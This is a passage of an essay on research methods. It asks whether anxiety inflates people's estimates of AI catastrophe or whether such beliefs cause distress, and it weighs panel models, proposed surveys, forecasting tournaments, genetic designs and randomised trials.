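Lucas (2023), in *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice*, used simulated data to show that under realistic assumptions the model is very likely to produce such false effects and can sometimes underestimate real ones. *The Cross-Lagged Panel Model Almost Always Provides Evidence for Causal Effects* describes a test on real data, using randomly selected pairs of variables from a large panel, all with correlations between 0.2 and 0.7. The model gave significant effects for 98% of the pairs, and the median effect was larger than the median in published research. A significant cross-lagged effect between distress and catastrophe estimates would therefore be very weak evidence that either one causes the other.

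### Comparing people with themselves

Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, proposed a version that separates stable differences between people from changes within a person. This random-intercept model first splits every answer into three parts:

answer = average for that survey + the person's usual difference from the average + their departure from it this time

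It then applies the two cross-lagged equations to the departures alone. This tests whether Hanna, when she is more distressed than usual, later gives a higher estimate than usual. In the example above, the departures are only noise, so the estimated effects would correctly be about zero in both directions.

Two things can even be related one way across people and the opposite way within one person. In Usami's example, people who exercise regularly have fewer heart attacks, but an intense session can bring one on in some people. Similarly, distressed people might give higher estimates than calm people, while Hanna's own estimate falls in a distressing month because she stops reading about AI.

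The random-intercept model needs at least three surveys. *Problematic smartphone use and academic procrastination over an academic year* cites a warning that the model can be unstable in small samples with fewer than four surveys.

Some researchers still defend the older model. In *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward*, Hamaker (2023) reports their argument that many psychological theories are about longer-lasting differences between people. Valentine's theory is one of these. If pain from infancy has kept both Hanna's distress and her estimate high throughout her adult life, neither departs from its usual level, and the random-intercept model will count both as stable differences between her and other people. Finding no effect with that model would be evidence against the idea that a terrible winter can raise someone's estimate, but not against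 Valentine's theory.

One alternative is to measure the likely common causes, such as neuroticism, and adjust for them. *Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model* defends this as reasonable in many studies. It works only if investigators identify all the important common causes and measure them well. Another alternative is to recruit people before they have heard the arguments about AI. They would then form their estimates during the study, and investigators could see whether people who were already distressed formed higher ones.

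### When the news moves both

A random intercept removes the influence of stable causes, such as temperament, but not that of causes that change over time, most obviously news.

The online panic of September 2026 is an example. Axios reports that Evan Hubinger backed Jacob Coxon's warning and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, wrote that without better alignment he expected humanity to "permanently lose control of it". A calm reader could reasonably have raised their estimate after hearing this from people so close to the work, and the same news might also have made them sleep badly.

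The model subtracts the average for each survey, so this would not matter if everyone reacted equally. But Hanna might follow the story for months while her brother hears about it once. In a 2026 paper, *Spurious effects in random-intercept cross-lagged panel models*, Sorjonen, Nilsonne and colleagues simulated data in which two variables shared a temporary influence but had no effect on each other. When this influence persisted from one survey to the next, the random-intercept model gave false positive effects.

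These false effects can be large. Suppose that differences in how closely people are following AI news account for half of the variation in their departures, for both distress and estimates, and that these differences correlate at 0.8 from one survey to the next. The rest is noise. Departures in distress and in estimates will correlate at 0.5 within a survey and at 0.4 (0.5 × 0.8) between one survey and the next. Each variable will also correlate at 0.4 with itself in the next survey. The cross-lagged effect will be

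(0.4 − 0.4 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5²) ≈ 0.27

in both directions, which is larger than the false effect of 0.16 from the older model.

Sorjonen and colleagues suggest checking for this by running the analysis backwards. If distress raises estimates, then among people who end up with the same estimate, those who were more distressed should have started with lower estimates. They applied this test to a study of 1,856 Dutch teenagers, which had concluded that low self-esteem and problem eating each led to the other. The backward effects had the wrong sign, so the original result may have been an artifact. However, the test can also reject a real effect if something else affects both variables within the same survey.

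Investigators could ask people how much AI news they read and adjust for the answers. But distress may lead people to read more of it. If that reading then raises their estimates, adjusting for it would hide part of the effect of distress. The amount of news people read may also be a weak guide to how much it affects them. *Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)*, a survey of Czech university students, found only a weak correlation between fear of nuclear war and how often students followed news of the war in Ukraine.

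Events that affect distress but give no information about AI, such as the death of Hanna's father, would be more useful to study. If people's estimates tend to rise after a bereavement, AI news is unlikely to explain the rise.

### How long to wait between surveys

Surveys too far apart can miss a real effect. Suppose that any departure from a person's usual level halves every month, and that an estimate one standard deviation above usual adds 0.2 standard deviations to distress a month later. The effect on distress after k months is k × 0.2 × 0.5^(k−1):

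| Months between surveys | Effect of the earlier estimate on later distress |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.04 |
| 12 | 0.001 |

An annual survey would miss this effect. Dormann and Griffin (2015) derived methods for working out the best gap between two surveys, but those methods require some idea of how quickly the variables change, and nobody has measured this for catastrophe estimates.

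Short gaps between surveys cause problems too. If Hanna slightly misreads twenty news stories over a year because she is anxious, her estimate will hardly change in any one week. And if learning something frightening upsets people within minutes, even weekly surveys will show distress and estimates changing at the same time.

### Does fear lead to later distress?

The closest long follow-up of a fear of mass death comes from Finland. In the weeks before the Gulf War of January 1991, pupils at ten high schools reported how often they had feared nuclear war in the past month. Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues (2004), in *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders*, analysed the answers of 626 pupils who also completed a questionnaire on recent psychological symptoms in 1995. Of those who had feared nuclear war at least once a week, 42% had enough symptoms in 1995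 to suggest a common mental disorder, compared with 24% of those who had not feared it at all.

Poikolainen and colleagues then adjusted for trait anxiety and for immature ways of coping, such as denial. Weekly fear was still associated with about twice the odds of a disorder (odds ratio 2.0, 95% confidence interval 1.3 to 3.2). High trait anxiety was associated with about 4.5 times the odds, compared with low trait anxiety.

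This is some evidence that frequent fear of a catastrophe comes before distress, but it doesn't show that believing in the catastrophe caused the distress. The pupils reported how often they were afraid, not how likely they thought war was. They also didn't complete the symptom questionnaire in 1990, so some may already have been unwell, although Poikolainen and colleagues excluded those who had used mental health services by 1991. The Cold War was also ending, so pupils who feared nuclear war every week in 1990 probably feared it less by 1995. If the fear itself had been making them ill, many should have recovered. Poikolainen and colleagues accept that the fear may have been a sign of an underlying vulnerability.

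*Does concern regarding climate change impact subsequent mental health?* (Major-Smith, Halstead and Major-Smith, 2025) found little evidence that concern about climate change affected later mental health. It used data from a long-running study of people born in the Avon area of England in the early 1990s. Participants reported their level of concern at about age 30 and answered questionnaires on anxiety and depression one to two years later. The analysis included 5,146 people and adjusted for earlier mental health, neuroticism and social background. Major-Smith and colleagues fixed their methods before they had access to the mental health data, so they could not have chosen an analysis to suit the result.

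But 89% of participants were at least somewhat concerned, so there were few unconcerned people to compare them with. Many had probably been concerned for years and had adapted. Concern is also milder than dread, and Major-Smith and colleagues warn that their result may not apply to severe climate anxiety. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites a New Zealand study that did find an effect. People who were more concerned about climate change became more distressed over the following year.

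### Does distress lead to later beliefs?

Some researchers had an unusual opportunity during the pandemic because they had measured people's anxiety before the threat existed. *Associations between COVID-19 Risk Perceptions and Mental Health, Wellbeing, and Risk Behaviours* (Dyer, Sallis and colleagues, 2022) used the same English study as Major-Smith and colleagues, but included data from the mothers as well. About 5,000 people answered questions on COVID-19 in the early summer of 2020, and their anxiety had been measured 3 to 17 years earlier.

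People who had been anxious before the pandemic had 1.64 times the odds of scoring above average for perceived risk. This score combined worries about the virus with beliefs about how likely infection was, how severe it would be and how much impact it would have. When Dyer and colleagues separated the two, earlier anxiety predicted the worries but did not clearly predict the beliefs. The belief score came from only three questions, so a small effect is still possible. But the result suggests that an anxious person may dread a new threat more than other people do without thinking it much more likely.

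During the pandemic, people with an above-average belief score had 1.5 times the odds of a probable anxiety disorder in the same survey, even after adjustment for earlier anxiety. A single survey can't show whether the anxiety or the beliefs came first.

Dyer and colleagues also used scores that summarise a person's genetic tendency towards anxiety, depression or wellbeing, which fear of COVID-19 cannot change. People with a genetic tendency towards depression perceived somewhat more risk, and those with a tendency towards wellbeing perceived less, but neither score predicted the beliefs alone. The anxiety score, the weakest of the three, did not clearly predict anything. People with a higher genetic risk of anxiety or depression were also slightly less likely to complete the questionnaires, so the true associations may be stronger.

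An American panel is closer to what a study of AI would need, because it collected probabilities. *How personality traits shape susceptibility to mental distress in times of crisis* (Angrisani, Atella and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 4,030 adults in up to 36 surveys between 2019 and 2024. Participants estimated their chance of dying from the coronavirus within three months, from 0 to 100, and answered four questions about anxiety and low mood. People who had scored high on neuroticism before the pandemic were more distressed during it and perceived more risk. These were personal risks, such as dying or losing a job, which are also the kind that anxious patients mainly overestimate.

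Angrisani and colleagues compared people with different personalities. Their data could also show whether a person's distress or their estimate tended to change first. This analysis would take little effort and be good practice for a study of AI, since the same news was affecting both distress and estimates throughout. A five-survey study of Finnish workers, *COVID-19 Anxiety and Wellbeing at Work in Finland during 2020–2022*, found that when a person's general distress rose, their anxiety about COVID-19 tended to rise too. The changes were measured over the same period, so the result doesn't show which came first.

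The panel study that measured the most relevant belief is British. Helminen, Jokela and Elovainio (2026), in *Disentangling Climate Worry and Psychological Distress*, analysed data from 34,318 people, who said twice, about six years apart, how far they agreed that climate change is beyond control and "it's too late to do anything". They also reported twelve symptoms of distress.

People who felt worthless in the first survey were slightly more likely to think it was too late in the second, six years later. This cross-lagged effect was 0.066, the largest between a symptom and a belief in either direction. But people who felt under strain in the first survey were slightly less likely to think it was too late in the second (−0.032), and believing it was too late predicted slightly less strain later (−0.016). On average, distress had larger effects on beliefs than beliefs had on distress, but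 earlier symptoms accounted for at most 0.5% of the variation in any later belief.

Helminen and colleagues had only two surveys, so they had to use the older kind of model, and they acknowledge that stable traits such as neuroticism could explain their results. Six years is also long enough for most temporary effects to disappear. Still, if the difference between worthlessness and strain holds for AI, a depressed researcher might conclude that catastrophe is inevitable while a tense one keeps working to prevent it, and a study that combined all symptoms into one score could miss both effects.

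### A panel on AI

The closest study to a panel on AI risk is Kestin and Soares's survey before and after the Harvard talk, but it covered only a single event. A proper panel could use existing methods and would need only a few thousand people and the time to follow them.

The investigators could recruit about 2,000 people from two groups, first-year students in subjects that lead to AI work and applicants to introductory AI safety courses. Few of the students would enter the field. More of the applicants would, but most would already have heard the arguments about AI risk. The investigators should analyse the groups separately, because combining groups that differ in both anxiety and estimates can create a correlation that exists in neither group.

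If 100 of the 2,000 eventually take an AI safety job or fellowship, the investigators could measure how much the entrants' earlier anxiety differed from everyone else's to within about 0.2 standard deviations. That would be precise enough to detect a difference of nearly 0.4, like the one found between male effective altruists and other men.

Participants would answer a short survey every month for three years. Angrisani and colleagues' data suggest that people will put up with this, since 52% of their participants answered at least 32 of the 36 surveys. Monthly answers also allow investigators to test longer gaps by leaving some months out. The survey would cover:

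| Subject | Question | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Anxiety and low mood over the past two weeks, without mentioning AI | To keep distress separate from beliefs about AI |
| Catastrophe estimate | Chance of superintelligence by 2050, and chance of catastrophe if it arrives | To show which judgement changes |
| Control hazard | Chance of a major asteroid impact by 2050 | To show whether all risk estimates rise together |
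| News and reading | Which recent AI stories and arguments the person has read | To identify common causes |
| Personal events | Bereavement, separation, illness or job loss | To find distress that has nothing to do with AI |
| Work | Job, hours and length of contract | To separate the effects of working conditions |

Participants would also complete a full personality questionnaire at the start, before anyone had entered the field, and again each year.

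The estimates will be noisy. In Kestin and Soares's audience, people's average confidence in their own estimates was only 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 5, so many might give a different number a week later without having changed their minds. Asking for the estimate in two ways in each survey would show how much of the change between surveys is noise. The investigators should also check that their results don't depend on one wording. *Relationship between perceived risk and compliance with infection control measures*, a Norwegian COVID-19 study, repeated its analysis with 15 combinations of its questions about risk.

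Asking people about extinction every month might itself make them anxious. To find out, the investigators could randomly choose a few hundred participants to answer only once a year and compare them with the rest.

The investigators would send extra surveys after major news, which they would define in advance, for example as a story about AI catastrophe that leads three named news sites on the same day. A random half of the panel would get a survey the next day, the other half would get it a week later, and everyone would get one after a month. The regular surveys would show how people had felt before the news.

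News will often raise distress and estimates together, so the surveys taken as people calm down are the most informative. If fear was keeping the estimates high, they should fall as the fear fades. If people learned something from the news, their estimates should stay high after the distress has passed. Reassuring news in the meantime could also lower estimates, so the surveys need to ask what people have read.

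Bereavements would test the distress-first explanation most clearly. Investigators should not send grieving people a special survey about human extinction, but the regular monthly one would be enough, and participants could skip it. If 75 participants lost someone close to them during the three years, and people's estimates typically moved by about 1 in log-odds between the surveys before and after the loss, the investigators would have a good chance of detecting an average rise of about 0.3 in log-odds, such as from 15% to 19%.

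## What would comparing calm and anxious people show?

Comparing calm and anxious people who have seen the same evidence would show whether temperament affects how people judge it. Nobody appears to have made this comparison for AI catastrophe. Sceptics and worried experts who discussed AI risk for months still disagreed enormously, but distress could probably explain only a small part of a disagreement that large.

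### Calm believers and anxious sceptics

On LessWrong, a user called Whestler, who was having a bad time with thoughts of AI doom, asked whether therapy had helped anyone. One reply pointed out that some people with high estimates have no anxiety or depression. Whestler partly agreed, saying they had felt better when they avoided the subject, though their beliefs hadn't changed.

A calm person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 60% shows that distress is not necessary for a high estimate, and an anxious person who puts it at 1% shows that distress is not sufficient for one. But distress could still affect estimates on average, just as smoking causes lung cancer even though some people who have never smoked get it and most smokers never do.

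We should expect to find some calm people with high estimates whether or not distress raises estimates. Suppose again that the median estimate is 5%, that estimates have a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds, and that they correlate with distress at 0.2. About 35% of people with estimates over 50% would then be calmer than average. If the correlation were 0.5, about 14% would still be calmer than average.

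Someone who is calm now may also have been anxious when they formed their estimate. Suppose anxiety raised Hanna's estimate when she was 22, and a job in AI safety then made her feel useful. At 30 she would be calm, but her estimate would have come partly from anxiety. The psychologist Matthew Billet, who studies beliefs about the end of the world, told the broadcaster DW that some believers can tolerate threats that distress other people. They expect to play a part in the apocalypse and expect a utopia after it. Hanna may not expect a utopia, but believing that her work matters might calm her in a similar way.

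### Giving everyone the same evidence

A fair comparison needs people of different temperaments who have seen the same evidence. Comparing anxious AI safety researchers with calm bankers would be unfair, because the researchers have read far more about AI.

At the Harvard talk, everyone heard the same 13-minute case for catastrophe, followed by a 35-minute conversation in which Kestin put counterarguments to Soares. If Kestin and Soares had added a short questionnaire on trait anxiety, they could have checked whether anxious people's estimates rose more. But they would have needed a bigger audience. A third of the 89 people gave a higher estimate afterwards. If half the audience had been anxious and half calm, the difference between the two groups in the share who raised their estimates would have had a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

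A better version would recruit about 400 people who know little about AI risk, since newcomers have the most room to change their minds. Investigators would measure trait anxiety a few weeks in advance, with questions that don't mention AI. They would then give a random half of the participants a strong argument that catastrophe is likely and the other half a strong argument that it is unlikely. If anxious people shift their estimates more than calm people in whichever direction the text argues, they are easier to persuade in general. If they raise their estimates more than calm people after the first text but lower them less after the second, anxiety is probably affecting how they weigh the evidence.

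The survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* had part of this design. It assigned AI experts at random to one of four readings, which included a vivid scenario of the near future and a news article that didn't mention extinction. The experts' views hardly changed after any of them. But only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per reading, and the survey didn't measure temperament, so a strong effect on anxious experts could have gone unnoticed.

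Anxiety could affect people's estimates by leading them to choose more frightening things to read. An experiment like this gives everyone the same text to exclude that effect, so it would show only how temperament affects people's judgement of what they have read.

### How adjustment can hide the effect

Researchers who can't control what people read may try to make the comparison fair with statistics. They might compare anxious and calm people who say they accept the same arguments. Like adjusting for how much AI news people read, this can hide the effect they are looking for.

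Suppose that 100 anxious people and 100 calm people read an essay arguing that humans couldn't switch off a superintelligence. The argument convinces 60 of the anxious people and 40 of the calm ones, and the whole of that difference is due to anxiety. Everyone who accepts the argument puts the chance of catastrophe at 40%, and everyone who rejects it says 5%. The average estimates are:

anxious: 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 5% = 26%

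calm: 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 5% = 19%

Anxiety has raised the average estimate by seven percentage points. But calm and anxious people who accept the argument both say 40%, and those who reject it both say 5%. An investigator who compared calm and anxious people only within each of these groups would conclude that anxiety has no effect, when it raised estimates by making the argument more convincing.

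The adjusted result can even show an effect in the wrong direction. Perhaps calm people accept the argument only if they have seen experiments that support it, and those experiments raise their estimates further. Among the people who accept the argument, the calm ones will have higher estimates, and anxiety will seem to lower estimates.

Adjusting for knowledge of AI safety is risky too. In the survey of experts, the least concerned people were also the least familiar with the field's main concepts, and worry may have led some of the others to study those concepts. It is safer to adjust only for things that anxiety can't have changed, such as age, or things measured before anxiety could have changed them.

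### Why discussion doesn't produce agreement

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought together people who disagree about AI risk. In 2022 it ran a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side persuaded the other much in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

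The second project was smaller and more intensive. In 2023, 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking on video calls, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public.

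Both groups thought powerful AI was about 90% likely by 2100, and each could summarise the other's arguments well, so neither doubt about whether it is coming nor misunderstanding seems to explain the gap. They differed more about how to reason. Sceptics tended to think that humanity would die out only if a long series of things went wrong, and that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants trusted theoretical arguments more, and tended to think that survival would require a long series of things to go right.

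Rosenberg and colleagues don't know why the groups reason so differently, but they suggest some combination of knowledge about AI, professional training, personality, social incentives and other factors. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* notes that the sceptics met more deadlines and may have been more conscientious, and that some early reviewers suspected the concerned group was more open to new experiences. (AE Studio's alignment researchers did score high on openness, though against a poor comparison group.) Neuroticism isn't among the suggestions, and the published analysis doesn't compare the groups' anxiety levels.

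Distress is unlikely to explain much of the gap between the sceptics' final median of 0.12% and the concerned participants' 20%, a difference of 5.3 in log-odds. If one standard deviation of distress adds 0.4 to the log-odds, the concerned participants would have to be about 13 standard deviations more distressed than the sceptics to explain the whole gap. A difference of two standard deviations, which would be very large, would explain only 15%.

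The groups' longer-term forecasts are also evidence against general gloom as the explanation for their disagreement. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including very low human wellbeing, the median sceptic gave a 30% chance and the median concerned participant 40%, a gap of only about 0.4 in log-odds. If the concerned participants were simply gloomier people, they should have given a much higher estimate here too. They mainly expected change to come sooner, with a median date of 2045 for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future, compared with 2450 for the sceptics.

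Nor were the sceptics all unworried. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

Karger and colleagues suggest that participants in the first tournament failed to agree because people who expect no embarrassing feedback on their accuracy may look mainly for evidence that confirms what they already think. Consistent with this, the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Either anxiety or a calm attachment to a theory could produce this pattern.

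To test whether anxiety affects estimates, investigators should compare anxious and calm people within each group. The two groups came from different professions and social circles, so a difference in anxiety between them would be hard to interpret. With 11 people in each group, though, even a fairly strong correlation within a group could easily be due to chance.

### Asking about an asteroid

If distress makes people expect the worst in general, it should raise their estimates for dangers that have nothing to do with AI. Suppose that one standard deviation more distress adds 0.4 to a person's log-odds, the size of effect that a correlation of 0.2 would imply. This multiplies the odds by e^0.4, or about 1.49. The table shows the result if the effect applies to every danger and if it applies only to AI, using made-up starting estimates:

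| Danger | Average distress | More distress, general effect | More distress, effect on AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 10% | 14.2% | 14.2% |
| Nuclear extinction | 1% | 1.5% | 1% |
| Asteroid extinction | 0.01% | 0.015% | 0.01% |

The general effect is the same size for every danger only when measured in log-odds, so investigators should compare changes on that scale. They also need to let people give very small probabilities, because both asteroid answers would round to zero in whole percentages. Everyone should answer in the same format. When researchers asked members of the public about extinction in odds instead of percentages, the estimates were about a million times lower.

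An asteroid is an imperfect control because astronomers have published the risk, and a frightened person who remembers their figure may simply repeat it. It would help to ask about dangers with less certain probabilities too, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and about something unlikely but harmless, such as the discovery of alien life by 2050. If distressed people also give higher numbers than calm people for alien life, they may just be more willing to give high numbers.

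The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants in the 2022 tournament who gave higher estimates of AI risk also tended to give higher estimates for biological risks and the use of nuclear weapons. Distress could cause this pattern, but so could a considered belief that civilisation is fragile, or a fear that AI will help people make weapons.

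Experts also gave higher estimates than superforecasters for both AI and nuclear weapons. Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster in the tournament put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. For nuclear weapons, the figures were 0.074% for superforecasters and 0.55% for nuclear experts. The gap is about 2 in log-odds for both dangers. Experts may give higher estimates because they know more about the danger, or because people who already fear a danger are more likely to specialise in it.

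If distressed people give higher estimates only for AI, that would count against a general bias in how they judge risk. Fear could still be raising those estimates, though, because they may fear only AI. Patients with anxiety disorders often overestimate the danger they fear but judge other dangers normally. Hanna could be calm and accurate about asteroids while her dread of AI raised her estimate of AI catastrophe to 60%.

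### A general sense of doom

A general bias need not come from distress. *Against a General Factor of Doom* (Heninger, 2022) suggests that some people first decide how bad the future looks and then answer every specific question to match. It starts with a survey in which climate experts who expected severe damage were more opposed to deliberately cooling the planet, although one might expect them to favor it more.

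Heninger lists nine questions about AI, including how soon human-level AI will arrive, how hard it is to teach an AI human values and how hard it is to enforce good rules. The answers to some of these should be related, but if someone gives the gloomiest answer to all nine, a general sense of doom may be responsible. Heninger had the impression that many people's answers were correlated, but had no good evidence for this. A quick look at a few pairs of answers in a survey of machine learning researchers, most of whom don't work on safety, showed no obvious correlation.

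A general sense of doom could affect estimates for AI more than estimates for an asteroid. Suppose someone thinks four things must go wrong for AI to cause a catastrophe and gives each a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The overall estimate is 0.5⁴, or 6.3%. If gloom adds 0.4 to the log-odds at each step, each chance becomes 60% and the overall estimate becomes 12.8%. The overall log-odds rise by about 0.8, twice as much as for a danger the person judges in a single step. So a somewhat larger effect on AI than on an asteroid would not rule out a general bias. An engineered pandemic, which also requires several things to go wrong, would be a better comparison.

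Heninger also suggested checking whether people who are pessimistic about one field are pessimistic about others. The closest study so far is about religious and secular beliefs that the world will end. In *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, Matthew Billet and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,409 Americans from six religious and nonreligious groups. They asked how soon participants thought the end would come, whether humans or a god would cause it, how much control participants had over it and whether it would be good or bad (Petrova, 2026, *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*). Each participant then answered questions about one randomly chosen kind of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological (including unregulated AI).

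Nearly a third of participants thought the world would end in their lifetime. People who thought the end was near rated the global risk they read about as more severe, even after the researchers adjusted for neuroticism. Some people therefore seem to have a general expectation of disaster that an anxious temperament doesn't fully explain.

But the study can't show that the same people overrate every danger, because each participant rated only one kind. Participants also rated severity, not probability. Someone might have concluded that the end was near because they already thought climate change or AI was a severe danger. The adjustment for neuroticism tests whether apocalyptic belief matters among equally neurotic people, which is a different question from Hanna's. If neuroticism makes people more apocalyptic, and that makes them rate dangers as more severe, neuroticism still affects their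 ratings.

### Siblings and genes

If anxious people give higher estimates than calm people, differences in upbringing may be the reason. Perhaps anxious parents talk more about disasters and also have anxious children. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing siblings. If the more anxious sibling usually gives the higher estimate, their parents' income, religion and general outlook are unlikely to be the reason.

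Comparing a calm sister with an anxious one doesn't establish whether the anxiety or the high estimate came first unless someone measured their temperaments before they had heard of AI risk. Otherwise, a frightening forecast might have made one of them answer the personality questionnaire more anxiously. Siblings also grow up in partly different environments. One sister may have had a serious accident that changed both her temperament and her view of the world. Siblings can also influence each other. If one sister persuades the other to take AI risk seriously, their estimates will be closer together, and the effect of their different temperaments will look smaller.

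Identical twins share nearly all their genes as well as their home, so comparing them removes more of the alternative explanations. But errors in the questionnaire then matter more, because twins' true scores are similar. Suppose that the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 and that twins' scores correlate at 0.45. The reliability of the difference between two twins is

(0.8 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45) ≈ 0.64.

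A true effect of 0.4 in log-odds would then appear as about 0.25.

Genetic scores, like those in the English study of fear of COVID-19, offer a way to tell whether distress causes high estimates or the reverse. A neuroticism score adds up many genetic variants that are each slightly more common in neurotic people, and a person's catastrophe estimate can't change it.

The method needs a lot of people because the score predicts neuroticism only weakly. Suppose the score correlates with neuroticism at 0.2, and each standard deviation of neuroticism raises estimates by 0.2 standard deviations. The score and the estimates should then correlate at 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Dividing 0.04 by the score's correlation with neuroticism recovers the effect of neuroticism on estimates. Investigators would need about 4,900 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small, and nearly 20,000 if the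 score correlated with neuroticism at only 0.1. The English study had about 5,000 respondents, so it might be barely large enough if it added a question about AI.

The calculation also assumes that the variants affect estimates only through neuroticism. Some may also affect depression or how long people stay in education, either of which could change what they think about AI. Parents pass on their variants and create the home their children grow up in, so a child's score partly reflects the parents' behaviour. Comparing siblings' scores largely solves this problem, because each child inherits a random mix of the parents' variants. This comparison would need an even larger sample, since siblings' scores tend to be similar.

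Even a perfect genetic study would not show how temperament affects estimates. The genes behind a high score might make Hanna anxious, and her anxious mood might make the arguments seem stronger. They might lead her to read more frightening news, which would also raise a calm person's estimate if they read as much. Or they might lead her to work in AI safety, where she would pick up her colleagues' estimates. Her genes would have raised her estimate in all three cases, but her current mood would be keeping it high only in the first.

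## What would treating distress or changing beliefs show?

If distress is keeping people's estimates high, treating it should lower those estimates. If high estimates are causing distress, evidence that lowers the estimates should make people feel better. Investigators could test both by randomly assigning people to get treatment or the evidence, but nobody appears to have done this for AI catastrophe. A trial with 200 people could detect a large effect of distress on estimates, but detecting an effect as small as the surveys suggest would require about as many people as work in AI safety.

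### Two experiments

A LessWrong commenter proposed a version of both experiments in reply to Valentine's 2025 post. The first would test whether taking up a mental or physical health practice makes people who believe in AI risk feel better and makes them more likely to stop believing. The second would test whether people feel worse once they become convinced of the risk, or better once they become convinced that it isn't real. The commenter suggested measuring mood with a standard questionnaire or, for anyone who distrusts self-reports, with heart-rate readings from a smartwatch.

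If someone's estimate falls at about the time they start a treatment for distress, such as exercise, the treatment may not be the reason. Suppose Hanna reads a reassuring paper, lowers her estimate from 60% to 30%, decides that she may live to be old after all and takes up running. The paper lowered her estimate, even though she started running at about the same time. Random assignment avoids this problem. If a coin toss decides who gets a treatment, the treated and untreated groups will start out with similar temperaments, jobs and reading habits on average, so a later difference between their estimates probably comes from the treatment.

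Researchers could treat a random half of a group of distressed people, then compare the two halves' catastrophe estimates. If distress causes high estimates, the treated half should give lower ones. Researchers could also give a random half of participants evidence about AI risk, then compare the two halves' distress. If high estimates cause distress, distress should rise or fall with the estimates.

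Investigators could show participants alarming evidence, like the talk at Harvard, or reassuring evidence. Reassuring evidence seems better for people who are already distressed, since it would be hard to justify frightening them further. One person's account suggests it might also help them. A commenter on *Consider chilling out in 2028*, who appears to have helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast, had over the previous year come to expect advanced AI about a year later. The commenter said the change had been "really nice, psychologically". Investigators should still give participants the opposing arguments at the end.

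### A two-by-two trial

Investigators could run both experiments on the same people by randomly assigning each participant to treatment, evidence, both or neither. Everyone would report their distress and their estimate at the start and again at the end of the treatment period, which might last twelve weeks. Half of the treated participants and half of the untreated ones would then read the evidence, while the rest read something unrelated. Everyone would answer again a day, a month and a year after the reading.

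The table shows the average estimate the day after the reading, followed by the change in distress in standard deviations. The figures rest on made-up assumptions:

- Everyone starts with an estimate of 20%.
- The treatment lowers distress by 0.5 standard deviations.
- The evidence lowers estimates by 0.5 in log-odds.
- Where distress affects estimates, one standard deviation is worth 0.4 in log-odds, as a correlation of 0.2 would imply.
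- Where estimates affect distress, a fall of 0.5 in log-odds relieves 0.1 standard deviations of it. This is twice what a correlation of 0.2 would imply, because people have had no time to get used to the change.

| Explanation | Neither | Treatment only | Evidence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress-first | 20%, 0 | 17%, −0.5 | 13%, 0 | 11%, −0.5 |
| Estimate-first | 20%, 0 | 20%, −0.5 | 13%, −0.1 | 13%, −0.6 |
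| Selection or common cause | 20%, 0 | 20%, −0.5 | 13%, 0 | 13%, −0.5 |
| Feedback loop | 20%, 0 | 17%, −0.5 | 13%, −0.1 | 10%, −0.7 |

If treating distress without presenting new evidence lowers people's catastrophe estimates, distress was helping to keep those estimates high. If evidence alone lowers distress, the estimates were causing some of it. The trial can't distinguish selection into the field from a common cause, because under either explanation changing distress or the estimates wouldn't affect the other. Only a panel study that began before people entered the field could distinguish them.

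The table assumes that the effects of treatment and evidence add together. But if anxiety changes how people weigh evidence, treated people should respond more to the reassuring reading than untreated people do. The group that got both might then end up at 9% instead of 11%.

This extra effect is worth looking for because an estimate that rose during an anxious year may stay high even after treatment succeeds. A trial of treatment alone would then wrongly suggest that distress had never affected it. People's response to new evidence would be more informative, as would the survey a year later, when treated people would have read a year of news in a calmer state. Even then, a null result would not refute Valentine's claim about pain from infancy, since twelve weeks of treatment might not relieve that pain.

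### Why the choice of treatment matters

Cognitive behavioural therapy, though an obvious treatment for anxiety, is a poor choice for this trial because it also challenges the patient's beliefs. In the review of AI anxiety, Jo lists overestimating probability among the habits of thought that the therapy addresses. The therapist helps the patient identify a frightening thought, examine the evidence for it and consider alternatives. In Jo's example, "AI will completely replace my job" becomes the more balanced thought that AI may automate some tasks while human judgement remains crucial. If a therapist did the same with "AI will probably kill everyone" and Hanna's estimate fell from 60% to 40%, the therapist's arguments might have changed her mind, rather than her being calmer.

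A therapy can change people's probability estimates without detectably changing their distress. *Low-intensity mindfulness and cognitive–behavioral therapy for social anxiety* reports a pilot randomised trial in which participants' ratings of the probability of bad social outcomes changed relative to the control group's, but their social anxiety did not detectably change. If a trial lowered people's estimates of AI catastrophe without detectably lowering their distress, investigators could not attribute the lower estimates to reduced distress.

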